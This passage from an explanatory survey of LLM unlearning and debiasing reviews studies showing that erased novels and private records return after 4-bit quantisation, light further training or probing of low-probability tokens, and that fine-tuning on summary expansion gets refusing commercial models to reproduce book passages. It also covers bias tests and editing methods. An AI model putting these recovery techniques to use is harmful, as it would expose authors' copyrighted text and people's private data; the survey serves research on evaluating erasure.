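A model may still remember fan fiction about a novel after the novel is removed, though an author might expect it to do worse on the fan fiction too. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, trained Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then used NPO to remove one of the novels, which had come out after the model's original training. They ran a membership test on the fan fiction. The test was more likely to rate a sentence as still remembered if the model's internal activity on it differed more from its activity on the novel's own sentences.

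This experiment can't show that NPO left the novel in the weights. The forget set contained only the novel, but the training data also included the fan fiction. A model retrained without the novel would still have been trained on the fan fiction and should retain it.

A second experiment used sentences that the model had not trained on. Jia and colleagues trained a copy of the unedited model on the novel again and had it generate text. They kept generated sentences that this training had made more probable but that produced internal activity very different from that of the novel's sentences. They scored the generated sentences and the novel's own in the edited models, using seven common measures of forgetting. They did the same with toxic comments and biosecurity texts, using three models and two editing methods. In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average scores for the two kinds of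 sentence differed by more than half a standard deviation. The novel accounted for 42 of the comparisons, and 38 of those showed a difference this large. In all 38, the generated sentences appeared less thoroughly erased than the novel's own.

These figures describe the measures and don't show that the models recited the novel. The researchers kept only sentences to which the unedited model already assigned a fairly high probability, and a model that never trained on the novel might do the same. They had no retrained model to check this. The experiment does show that a good score on a book's own sentences is a poor guide to the score on text that draws on the book.

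### Rounding the weights

People who run open-weight models often *quantise* them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, did this to models that they had edited on MUSE. The table shows word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter novels, out of 100:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
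|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At full precision, NPO with the prediction penalty scored 12.4, close to the retrained model's 14.3, so the erasure appeared to have worked. At 4 bits its score rose to 70.9, while the retrained model's barely changed. On the news articles, the edited and unedited models scored nearly the same after both were rounded to 4 bits (34.1 and 34.2), though rounding also lowers the unedited model's recall. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, across the methods that included some protection for the retain set, the edited models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83%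 at 4 bits. Two more elaborate ways of rounding to 4 bits gave similar results.

The arithmetic of rounding explains the difference between 8 and 4 bits. With N bits, the stored value of a weight w is

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to zero, so an edit that moves a weight from 3 to 5 disappears. At 8 bits, 3 and 5 round to different numbers, so the edit survives. A few weights near the edge of an interval will round to a different value even after a tiny change, but most of a small edit vanishes at 4 bits, and the rounded model is nearly the same as the rounded original.

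This test is the most worrying of the four for a developer who releases weights, because users may restore the erased passages by accident. A hobbyist may do so by compressing an edited model to run it on a laptop.

### A little further training

An edited model will relearn the erased text if it trains on it again, so Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained edited models on related material that didn't contain the answers. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. The further training covered some of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's books but left out every question that mentioned "Le Petit Sultan". Before this training, the edited model answered "Tensor Law" when asked about the author's most famous books. Afterwards, it correctly answered "Le Petit Sultan". Because the author is invented,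 the model must have learned the title before it was edited.

When the original edit was light, further training brought such titles back in more than 70% of cases. The rate was similar when the model had to recover Hermione Granger's name from Harry Potter passages that never mentioned her. Further training worked less often when the model had gone through more editing steps.

Hu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a copyright complaint. They had Llama 2 7B memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then tried to erase it with several methods. Next, they trained the edited models further on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4 and containing none of the excerpt. On 15 passages of 80 words each, the models' continuations moved much closer to the original again, especially when the erasure method was gradient ascent or NPO, and some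 matched it word for word. Deeb and Roger (2024) later reported similar findings about further training.

To test what makes erased text come back, the researchers had a model memorise lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark". They erased the lists and then trained the model on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had occurred seven times in each list, the model always produced it again after 17 training steps. With three occurrences it did so 23% of the time, and with one it never did. A chorus that appears on hundreds of web pages may therefore be easier to bring back than a paragraph the model saw once, although lists of names are only a rough proxy for lyrics.

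Recovery depends on how closely the new training text resembles the erased text. Gibberish brought back the erased pair in 9% of cases, lists of English women's names in 20%, and English fragments ending in "Anthony" in 100%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes most of the effect to shared sentence structure and only a limited part to shared subject matter. If that is right, a developer can't prevent recovery just by keeping people from training the model on the erased text's topic.

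### Personal data

The most recent figures, from August 2026, concern personal data, not copyrighted text. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people with birth years, blood types, Canadian postcodes and insurance numbers. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on these records and tried to erase some of the records with five methods. They then audited the edited models with full access to the weights.

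After gradient ascent with a prediction penalty, DeepSeek 7B answered questions about the erased postcodes with nonsense. But the edit had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's probability rankings, and the auditors recovered about 97% of them by choosing the least probable letter or digit that could fill each position. This test covered the postcodes of only five people, but the same check on a retrained model did no better than chance.

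Training the model to answer "I don't know" hid the data even less well. When the auditors considered only digits that could form a plausible birth year, the average error fell from 0.82 to 0.03, where 0 means every year is correct. NPO hid the data better, but a longer search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing.

Looking for the least probable answer is unlikely to recover erased text from a novel. A digit has ten possible values, but the next token in a story has tens of thousands, and even an unedited model assigns most of them a very low probability.

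### Why the memory survives

Editing methods usually make small changes to the weights, because large ones ruin the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that MUSE's edits used a peak learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) of 0.00001. Meta trained Llama 3 8B at up to 0.0003, thirty times as high. A retain term also discourages any change that affects other text. Under these constraints, the easiest solution is to make the model less likely to start the erased passage, without changing the many weights that would let it continue.

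Two of the experiments support this account. When Reisizadeh and colleagues followed a leaked answer token by token, the edited model gave the first revealing token a low probability. Once that token was sampled by chance, the model predicted the rest with high confidence. In the experiment with first names, the further training never included "Mark", but as "Anthony" became more probable again, "Mark" also became more probable as the name after it. The edit had lowered the probability of both names but left the link between them in place.

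Erased text is harder to recover after larger changes to the model. In the quantisation tests, only gradient ascent without a retain term kept the model from reproducing any of the novels at 4 bits, and it also destroyed everything else the model could do. A developer therefore has to choose between an edit that is easy to undo and one that damages more of the model's abilities.

But small changes to the weights can't be the whole explanation. In the study of personal data, rounding the edited models' weights recovered little by itself, yet auditors recovered the data by examining the same models' probabilities. Some edits evidently change the weights enough to withstand rounding but still leave recoverable traces of what they were meant to erase.

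### Methods built to resist recovery

Zhang and colleagues tried to make edits survive rounding. Their method, SURE, takes steps five to twenty times as large as MUSE's but changes only the parts of the network that matter most for the forget set. Combined with NPO and retain training, it lowered recall of the Harry Potter novels at 4 bits from 66.0 to zero. Knowledge of the material to be kept also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2 after rounding. The side effects were worse with gradient ascent, and the model's score on a test of general facts dropped from 6.7 to zero. The team says the method is very sensitive to its settings.

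A group that included some of SimNPO's developers designed NPO-SAM to withstand further training. It searches for weights at which the text stays forgotten even if the weights then shift slightly. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested NPO-SAM and SURE on MUSE's news articles, and with both methods, the models revealed more of the erased facts as they gave more answers. The test did not involve rounding or further training, but it suggests that an edit built to survive one kind of recovery may fail against another. Two of the researchers had also worked on NPO-SAM, so the test was not fully independent.

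Methods designed to prevent leaks under repeated sampling have had mixed results on TOFU. One adds a term to NPO that makes the model's answers less random. Its developers found that it reduced leaks, but Reisizadeh and colleagues measured a leak score of 0.764 at 128 answers, slightly worse than plain NPO. A second method, PMC, trains the model repeatedly on its own harmless answers. Its leak score was 0.149, but the model's average score on the authors it was supposed to remember fell from 0.369 to 0.235.

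Their own method, RULE, repeatedly samples answers from the edited model and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. With a retain term, it lowered the figure to 0.041 and slightly improved the score on the other authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues count this as almost no leakage. The retrained model scored 0.622, though, so the RULE model avoids the right answers far more often than a model never trained on them. RULE had a smaller advantage on the news articles, where it scored 0.68 at 128 answers, compared with 0.94 for NPO, and lost more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

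There is less evidence that the erasure withstands further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that breaking up the uniform sentence structure of the forget set prevents most of the recovery, speeds up the forgetting and preserves more of the model's other abilities, but the method's developers ran these tests themselves. Independent researchers have tested RMU. Hu and colleagues could restore an RMU model's answers to multiple-choice questions but not its ability to complete sentences, and they had more success when they knew which layer the edit had disturbed. They also found that edits made through a small set of added weights, a common way to save money, were particularly easy to reverse.

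### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about further training, based on an experiment with commercial models that nobody had edited to forget a book. The experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which refuse to recite long excerpts on request. The researchers trained the models to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries from 81 books that were not part of this training. In one version, the models trained only on novels by Haruki Murakami and were tested on books by 32 other authors. GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words before the training, and the run of about 460 words and the headline figure of 85–90% were measured after it.

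Cooper rejects the percentages because they count five-word matches, and also argues that the summaries can leak the text. The researchers discarded any matching five-word stretch that also appeared in the summary. But if a summary mentions that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a capable model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen that sentence.

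The problem appears in one of the paper's own checks, where GPT-4o's score for *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after training on computer-generated stories, although its longest verbatim run stayed at 18 words. Cooper also disputes the suggestion that readers could use the method to avoid paying for books. The prompts require a copy of the book, the output is a hundred times as long as the book, and the matching fragments are scattered through it. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o tests alone cost about $11,500.

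A revised version of the paper doesn't cite Cooper's note, but it includes analyses that bear on these objections. One divides the matched words by the length of the run in which they occurred:

| | Trained on Murakami, tested on other authors | Trained and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of book matched | 48.5% | 35.2% |
| Of this, in runs of 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
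| In runs of 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| In runs of 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| In runs of 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

These figures largely support Cooper's complaint. Runs of at least 50 words, well above the accepted minimum for extraction, make up only about 2.7% of the average book in the first column and 0.6% in the second. A few popular books are exceptions: GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of that length, and 43.6% of both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. The claim of extensive recovery holds for those books, even though the headline percentages are too high.

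Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of the score could be coincidence. When they compared each book with passages the models had written for unrelated books, the average match was 11.1%, well below the main results. But those passages came from summaries of other books, so this check can't detect leaks from a book's own summary. To address leaks, the researchers looked at how closely each summary resembled the original passage, and found almost no correlation with the longest verbatim run the models produced. That helps defend the long runs, which Cooper had never disputed, but doesn't settle how many of the five-word matches came from the summaries. The revised paper still lacks a test on books published after the models' training.

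The paper's most useful evidence on removal comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has published the model from before and after chatbot training. The raw version matched up to 92.0% of a book, with runs of up to 2,680 words. The chatbot version matched between 10.5% and 24.5%, and further training on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The percentages have the weaknesses that Cooper describes, but a run of 2,680 words can't come from a summary, so the raw model must have memorised some of this text. Chatbot training made the model much less likely to produce the text but left at least part of it in the weights. Liu and colleagues did not try the same procedure on a model deliberately edited to forget a book.

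## How are biased associations edited out of a model?

Researchers test for a stereotype by giving a model two versions of a sentence and checking which one it rates as more probable. They can't test for it by extraction, as they can for a lyric.

### Measuring bias with paired sentences

Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the test items in *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), which cover 321 terms for professions, races, religions and genders. Each item has three versions. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", for example, the blank can hold "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) or "fish" (nonsense). Five other workers checked each item, and the researchers kept the 16,995 items (83%) on which at least three agreed.

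A model's *language score* is how often it prefers a meaningful version to the nonsense, as a percentage, and the ideal is 100. Its *stereotype score* is how often it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two:

combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72. A perfect model gets 100, and one that always prefers the stereotype gets 0.

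*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) keeps the statement fixed and changes the group it describes, the reverse of StereoSet. Its 1,508 sentence pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including age, disability and nationality. One sentence in each pair is about a historically disadvantaged group in the United States and the other is about an advantaged one. The usual score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotypical sentence as more likely, so 50 is again neutral.

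Both tests have well-known faults. Critics, notably Su Lin Blodgett and others in a 2021 inventory of pitfalls in fairness datasets, object that the tests' scores are sensitive to the annotators' choices (noted in Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, 2023). *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that short, isolated pairs can't capture bias that emerges over a longer text. The stereotypes are also American, and *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a clean result on both tests doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

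One weakness of the scoring is that it counts a slight preference for the stereotype the same as an overwhelming one. Another is that a program that picks at random gets a combined score of 50, nearly as high as the 53.7 that Meta's original LLaMA 7B, a far more capable system, got on the gender items.

A more serious problem is that a large part of the measured gender bias seems to depend on the particular words that the crowdworkers chose. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the words that fill the gaps, such as "soft" and "determined", were replaced with synonyms from a dictionary database. Before any editing, Llama 3 8B's stereotype score for gender was 72.3 on the original items but 45.4 with the synonyms. The scores of three other models fell from between 65 and 71 to between 48 and 53. Some of the synonyms may have been unnatural in context, so this doesn't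 prove that the models are unbiased.

### Removing a direction

Some methods look for a *concept direction*, a direction in the space of a model's internal activity along which a concept such as gender varies. The idea comes from word vectors, an older technique that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", which suggests that gender corresponds to a consistent direction. But subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer" also gives a similar result. When occupations were arranged along the line from "she" to "he", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and philosopher were near the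 "he" end.

The vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", because it reflects all the contexts in which the word occurs. Counting phrases would not have revealed this association. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers tend to mention what they find unusual.

To remove a direction v of length 1 from a vector x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

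x′ = x − (x · v)v

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then x · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along v, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If "he" and "she" differ only along v, a word edited this way is equally similar to both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues corrected only gender-neutral words such as "nurse", not words like "brother", which refers to a man by definition. They also looked for *indirect bias* between neutral words. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of that association to gender. After the correction, the occupations nearest to "softball" were pitcher, infielder and major leaguer, although "bookkeeper" stayed in the top five.

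### From repeated projection to LEACE

A language model's vector for "nurse" changes with the sentence and the layer, so researchers estimate the gender direction from labelled examples. *Null It Out* (2020) trains a *linear classifier* to predict gender from the vectors. The classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction, which the method then removes. A new classifier can often still predict gender from what remains, because several directions each carry part of the information. The method therefore repeats the training and removal.

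Each round also removes information about other things. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of this procedure with a single step that removes the direction between the two groups' average vectors. The single step hid gender from linear classifiers about equally well and disturbed the similarities between other words less. The 35 rounds did better on a separate test of word associations. But most of their effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so the extra rounds were unlikely to be removing subtler forms of bias.

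*LEACE* (2023) explains why one removal can be enough. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. If women's and men's vectors have the same average, every linear classifier therefore gives both groups the same average output. The paper proves that equal averages are both necessary and sufficient to stop any linear classifier from predicting the group with a lower average loss than a constant guess. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, its formula can be written as

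x′ = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] × d

where d is the difference between the groups' averages, μ is the overall average and Σ records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. If they all vary equally and independently, this is the earlier projection, measured from the average. Otherwise, Σ adjusts how far each vector moves, so that the edit preserves more of the other information.

The guarantee does not rule out every way of recovering gender from the vector. Suppose one number in the vector is always 0 for men, while for women it is 1 in two-thirds of cases and −2 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to correct. But a program that checks whether the number is zero identifies the gender every time. Even ranking people by this number puts the woman above the man in two-thirds of pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same general point about rankings. The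 LEACE researchers doubt that anyone can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

Their own bias test used short biographies, each labelled with a gender and a profession. BERT, an older Google model, converted each biography into a vector, and a classifier predicted the profession from it. The researchers measured how much more often the classifier correctly identified people of one gender than the other within a profession, such as nursing. Across professions, LEACE reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, leaving only about a third of the improvement.

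LEACE equalises the average vectors for all women and all men, but not within each profession. Female and male nurses can still have different averages, and a refitted classifier can exploit that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore studies a stricter condition that applies within each category of the task. It also describes SPLINCE, a recent variant of LEACE that protects accuracy by preserving the relation between the vectors and the task label. SPLINCE does not by itself equalise the groups' averages within each profession.

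LEACE can also edit a text-generating model by removing a concept from the activity at every layer in turn. The researchers tested this with parts of speech (such as noun and verb) instead of gender. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69. Parts of speech matter to almost every sentence, so removing gender would probably raise the error much less. The experiment shows that the damage depends on how much the model relies on the concept, even when the edit is mathematically as small as possible.

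Direction removal has had a modest effect on StereoSet scores in newer models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the repeated projection method from *Null It Out* lowered Llama 3 8B's gender stereotype score only from 72.3 to 68.2 and left its race score almost unchanged. It lowered the gender score of the smaller Gemma 2B much more, from 69.3 to 52.2, but that model's language score fell by 12.5 points.

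*Beyond Forgetting* adapts RMU, the unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity towards a point along a random direction, and replaces that direction with one running between stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. On StereoSet items rewritten as questions, one version reduced the share of stereotypical answers from 52.7% to 47.7% and raised the share of anti-stereotypical ones from 35.8% to 40.2%. A second version reduced stereotypical answers further, to 45.6%, but mostly replaced them with unrelated answers, which rose from 11.5% to 16.8%. A lower stereotype rate can therefore be partly due to the model giving less sensible answers.

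### Editing the layers that carry the association

StereoSet measures a model's preferences but, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) observes, does not show where in the model they arise. Limisiewicz and colleagues looked for the location in the original LLaMA models and then edited the weights there. They gave the models prompts about various professions and measured how much more probable "he" was than "she" as the next word. To separate stereotypes from definitions, they fitted a simple equation to the results:

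P(he) − P(she) = aₛ × stereotype + a_f × factual gender + b

Human annotators had scored each profession from −1 (female) to 1 (male) for both factual gender and stereotype. "Lifeguard" scores 0 for factual gender and 0.6 for stereotype. For LLaMA 7B, aₛ = 0.235 and b = 0.072, so the equation predicts that "he" is about 21 percentage points more probable than "she" after a prompt about a lifeguard.

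The researchers used *causal tracing* to find the layers involved. They ran a prompt normally and recorded the model's internal activity, then ran it again with random noise added to the word for the profession, which hid the stereotype. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original output of one layer at one position in the sentence. A layer carried the association if restoring its output brought back the preference for "he" or "she".

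In LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, gender bias was most strongly linked to the lowest layers as they processed the profession and to layers 18 to 25 as they processed the last word before the pronoun. The researchers edited the upper layers because those seemed to carry less information about factual gender.

Their method, DAMA, works on the feed-forward part of each chosen layer, which transforms the activity at one word at a time. For each prompt, it calculates what output from that part would make the model continue with "he", "she" or "they". A statistical procedure then finds the directions in the layer's output that best link the professions to those pronouns. DAMA removes these directions by changing the weight matrix W:

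W_new = (I − P)W

Here P picks out the part of the output that lies along the directions, and I leaves a vector unchanged. The edit builds the earlier subtraction into the weights, for many directions at once (256 in LLaMA 7B). The edited model has the same size and speed as the original, and a user who downloads it also gets the correction.

| Model | Effect of stereotype (aₛ) | Effect of factual gender (a_f) | StereoSet score for gender | Easy science questions |
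|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 71.9 → 69.3 | 69.1% → 68.3% |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 71.4 → 68.6 | 70.6% → 70.3% |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 68.4 → 65.7 | 72.9% → 71.6% |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 69.5 → 67.1 | 73.9% → 67.7% |

In the 7B model, DAMA nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes on pronouns, even for professions not used to compute the edit. But it also removed 88% of the effect of factual gender. The edited model is therefore much less likely to write "she" after a word such as "waitress", the kind of link that Bolukbasi and colleagues took care to preserve. In the larger models, too, the factual effect fell nearly as much as the stereotypical one.

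The StereoSet scores fell by only two or three points. DAMA finds its directions from prompts about pronouns, while StereoSet's gender items are mostly about traits, so the two kinds of bias evidently depend on partly different weights. A developer who used only the pronoun test would conclude that the 7B model's gender bias was gone, even though StereoSet shows little change.

DAMA slightly reduced the 7B model's general ability, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 26.1 to 28.9. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The researchers say that the larger models' performance did not deteriorate, but in their results the 65B model lost 6.2 points on easy science questions and 4.0 on hard ones. All four models also became less accurate at working out which person a pronoun refers to, and the 30B model lost 7.3 points.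 Stereotypes often help with such questions, because many test sentences conform to them.

Comparisons with other methods show why DAMA edits directions instead of individual facts. MEMIT, a method for changing specific facts in a model, barely affected the bias, probably because its changes didn't carry over to new professions. Further training on randomly chosen pronouns reduced the StereoSet score to 62.9, better than DAMA's, but nearly doubled the perplexity, to 51.1.

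### BiasEdit

BiasEdit, which Xu and colleagues introduced with their synonym test, uses small neural networks called *editor networks* to calculate the changes. For a given batch of sentence pairs, each editor receives the gradient, the direction in which ordinary training would move a layer's weights to reduce the bias, and returns the change to make instead. Training teaches the editors which changes reduce bias without doing much other damage, while the original model's weights stay fixed.

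Two losses guide this training. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical:

debiasing loss = KL(P_stereotype ‖ P_anti-stereotype) + KL(P_anti-stereotype ‖ P_stereotype)

retention loss = KL(P_nonsense before the edit ‖ P_nonsense after the edit)

The debiasing loss penalizes differences between the edited model's predictions for the two meaningful sentences. It includes the KL divergence in both directions because the value changes when the two arguments are swapped. The retention loss penalizes changes to the predictions for nonsense sentences such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". The total loss is the debiasing loss plus λ times the retention loss.

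Xu and colleagues trained the editors on about 3,100 StereoSet items and tested them on another 1,292, with different words in the gaps. They edited only one feed-forward weight matrix in each of one to three layers near the top of the model. The table shows stereotype scores before and after, and the change in the language score for each category in the same order:

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Change in language score |
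|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 61.6 → 56.3 | 62.6 → 53.6 | −8.8 / −5.1 / −1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 | 64.2 → 55.9 | 62.4 → 47.4 | −4.8 / −4.4 / −5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 65.0 → 51.5 | 56.1 → 50.4 | −8.8 / −8.6 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 65.0 → 53.5 | 60.9 → 51.1 | −13.4 / −11.8 / −10.0 |

No earlier method in the comparison came as consistently close to 50. The edits also improved scores on CrowS-Pairs, where Llama 3 8B's score fell from 62.5 to 52.4 for gender, from 62.4 to 50.2 for race and from 73.3 to 54.9 for religion.

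However, these scores are averages over many edited models, not results for a single corrected model that a company could release, because the editors calculated each edit from a batch of test sentences. Xu and colleagues also reported the best results among several choices of layers. The test set has only 77 items on religion. With so few items, a model with no preference would score between about 39 and 61 in 95% of tests, so Llama's score of 60.9 before the edit was weak evidence of bias.

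Results with synonyms were mixed. BiasEdit brought most of the scores for race and religion closer to 50, but it moved Mistral's gender score from 48.2 to 58.2 and its religion score from 53.5 to 58.2. For Llama, the three scores after the edit match those on the original items to within 0.01, which is odd because the sentences are different.

Xu and colleagues report that editing has little or no effect on language ability, but their Llama results are hard to reconcile with that. On the gender items, the unedited model ranked nonsense above a meaningful word in about 4% of comparisons, and the edited one did so in about 18%. This loss doesn't show in StereoSet's combined score, which rises from about 53 to 81 because the gain on stereotypes outweighs it. Llama's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, also fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, although the other three models changed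 by less than 1.5 points.

The form of the losses may explain the damage. The debiasing loss is zero whenever the model gives "soft" and "determined" the same probability, even if editing has made both improbable. The retention loss keeps the probability of "fish" steady but doesn't ensure that the two sensible words remain more probable than "fish". It still helps a great deal, since without it the language scores of GPT-2 and Gemma fell by 28 to 62 points.

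Locating a bias in a model was also an imperfect guide to where to edit. Xu and colleagues found that the words for the group had their strongest influence in GPT-2's lowest layers, but editing the bottom layers generally harmed language ability more than editing the top ones, especially in Mistral and Llama. They suggest that the lower layers handle basic features of language, so a change there affects all the layers above.

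### Unlearning a stereotype

Other researchers have adapted the methods for erasing text. *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares two of them on Llama 2 7B and three of Meta's older OPT models. One, *partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning*, starts with questions that have no right answer. For example, a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the model is asked which of them was the secretary. For each possible answer, the method calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect that answer's probability. It divides the weights into groups and selects the 25% to 35% of groups where the two gradients differ most, assuming that these contribute most to the bias. It then changes only those weights to make the stereotypical answer less probable.

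The other method uses a task vector. The researchers trained a copy of each model on 14,872 biased sentences, from StereoSet and a collection of abusive online comments, and subtracted 0.6 times the resulting change from the original weights. The table gives scores on CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is neutral, and the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs: original | Selected gradients | Task vector | TriviaQA: original | Selected gradients | Task vector |
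|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 65.6 | 62.9 | 60.4 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| OPT 2.7B | 67.0 | 56.5 | 60.6 | 23.7 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| OPT 6.7B | 68.1 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 34.4 | 24.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.7 | 61.3 | 58.8 | 62.0 | 49.0 | 61.8 |

The two methods reduced bias about equally, but changing selected weights did much more damage. It lowered Llama 2's TriviaQA score by 13 points, and the model's longer answers sometimes degenerated into strings such as "A A B C A". The correct answer to each training question was the letter of an option, and the method did nothing to preserve the rest of the model's writing. Subtracting 0.6 of the task vector lowered Llama 2's scores by only 0.2 points on TriviaQA and 2.2 on common-sense reasoning. Subtracting all of it reduced bias further, but common-sense accuracy then fell by 6.9 points and the model's text sometimes became incoherent.

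Task vectors worked better on bias than on memorised books, where they had almost no effect in the tests by Fan and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that CrowS-Pairs only compares the probabilities of two similar sentences, so a slight shift can reverse their order. To stop a model from reciting a novel, an edit has to overcome probabilities that are often close to 1. In Llama 2, the task vector still left about half of the bias, measured as the CrowS-Pairs score's excess over 50.

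Dige and colleagues call this an 11.8% reduction because they measure it against the whole score of 66.7. The published version, *Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?* (Dige, Arneja and colleagues, 2024), gives 25.5% for Llama 2 and up to 40% for the OPT models. A 40% cut in a score of 67 would take it to about 40, well past neutral, so the newer percentages probably use a different scale. The published version also reports that task vectors, unlike DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers), make it easy to balance bias reduction against text quality.

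Debiasing can push a model past neutral, a risk that erasing a text does not involve. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) introduces BiasUnlearn, which applies NPO to stereotypical sentences and ordinary training to anti-stereotypical ones. Both push the model in the same direction, and neither stops at the neutral score of 50, so long training can produce the opposite bias. Mixing a few anti-stereotypical sentences into the forget set slows this shift.

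*MASCRDM* (2026), which reproduces BiasUnlearn on the newer Qwen3-8B as a baseline, gives the full loss:

loss = α₁ × NPO loss on stereotypes + α₂ × training loss on anti-stereotypes + α₃ × KL divergence on unrelated text

The last term keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones. If the stereotype score for any category falls below 50, the method swaps the two sets for that category, so the model forgets anti-stereotypes and retains stereotypes. Training stops when every category is within two points of 50.

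That rule ends the process once the model scores well on StereoSet, so the score is no longer independent evidence that the method worked. Nadeem and colleagues published StereoSet without a training set because they wanted it to measure the biases that models acquire from ordinary text, but BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn train on its sentences. Dige and colleagues also train their task vectors on StereoSet sentences, although their evaluation on CrowS-Pairs uses sentences from a different source.

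## Does a bias correction hold outside the test?

A method that trains on StereoSet's sentences can score well on StereoSet without changing how the model treats people elsewhere. To check whether a correction holds more broadly, researchers look for the same bias in a form it didn't target. An early test of this kind used word vectors.

### Words that stayed grouped by gender

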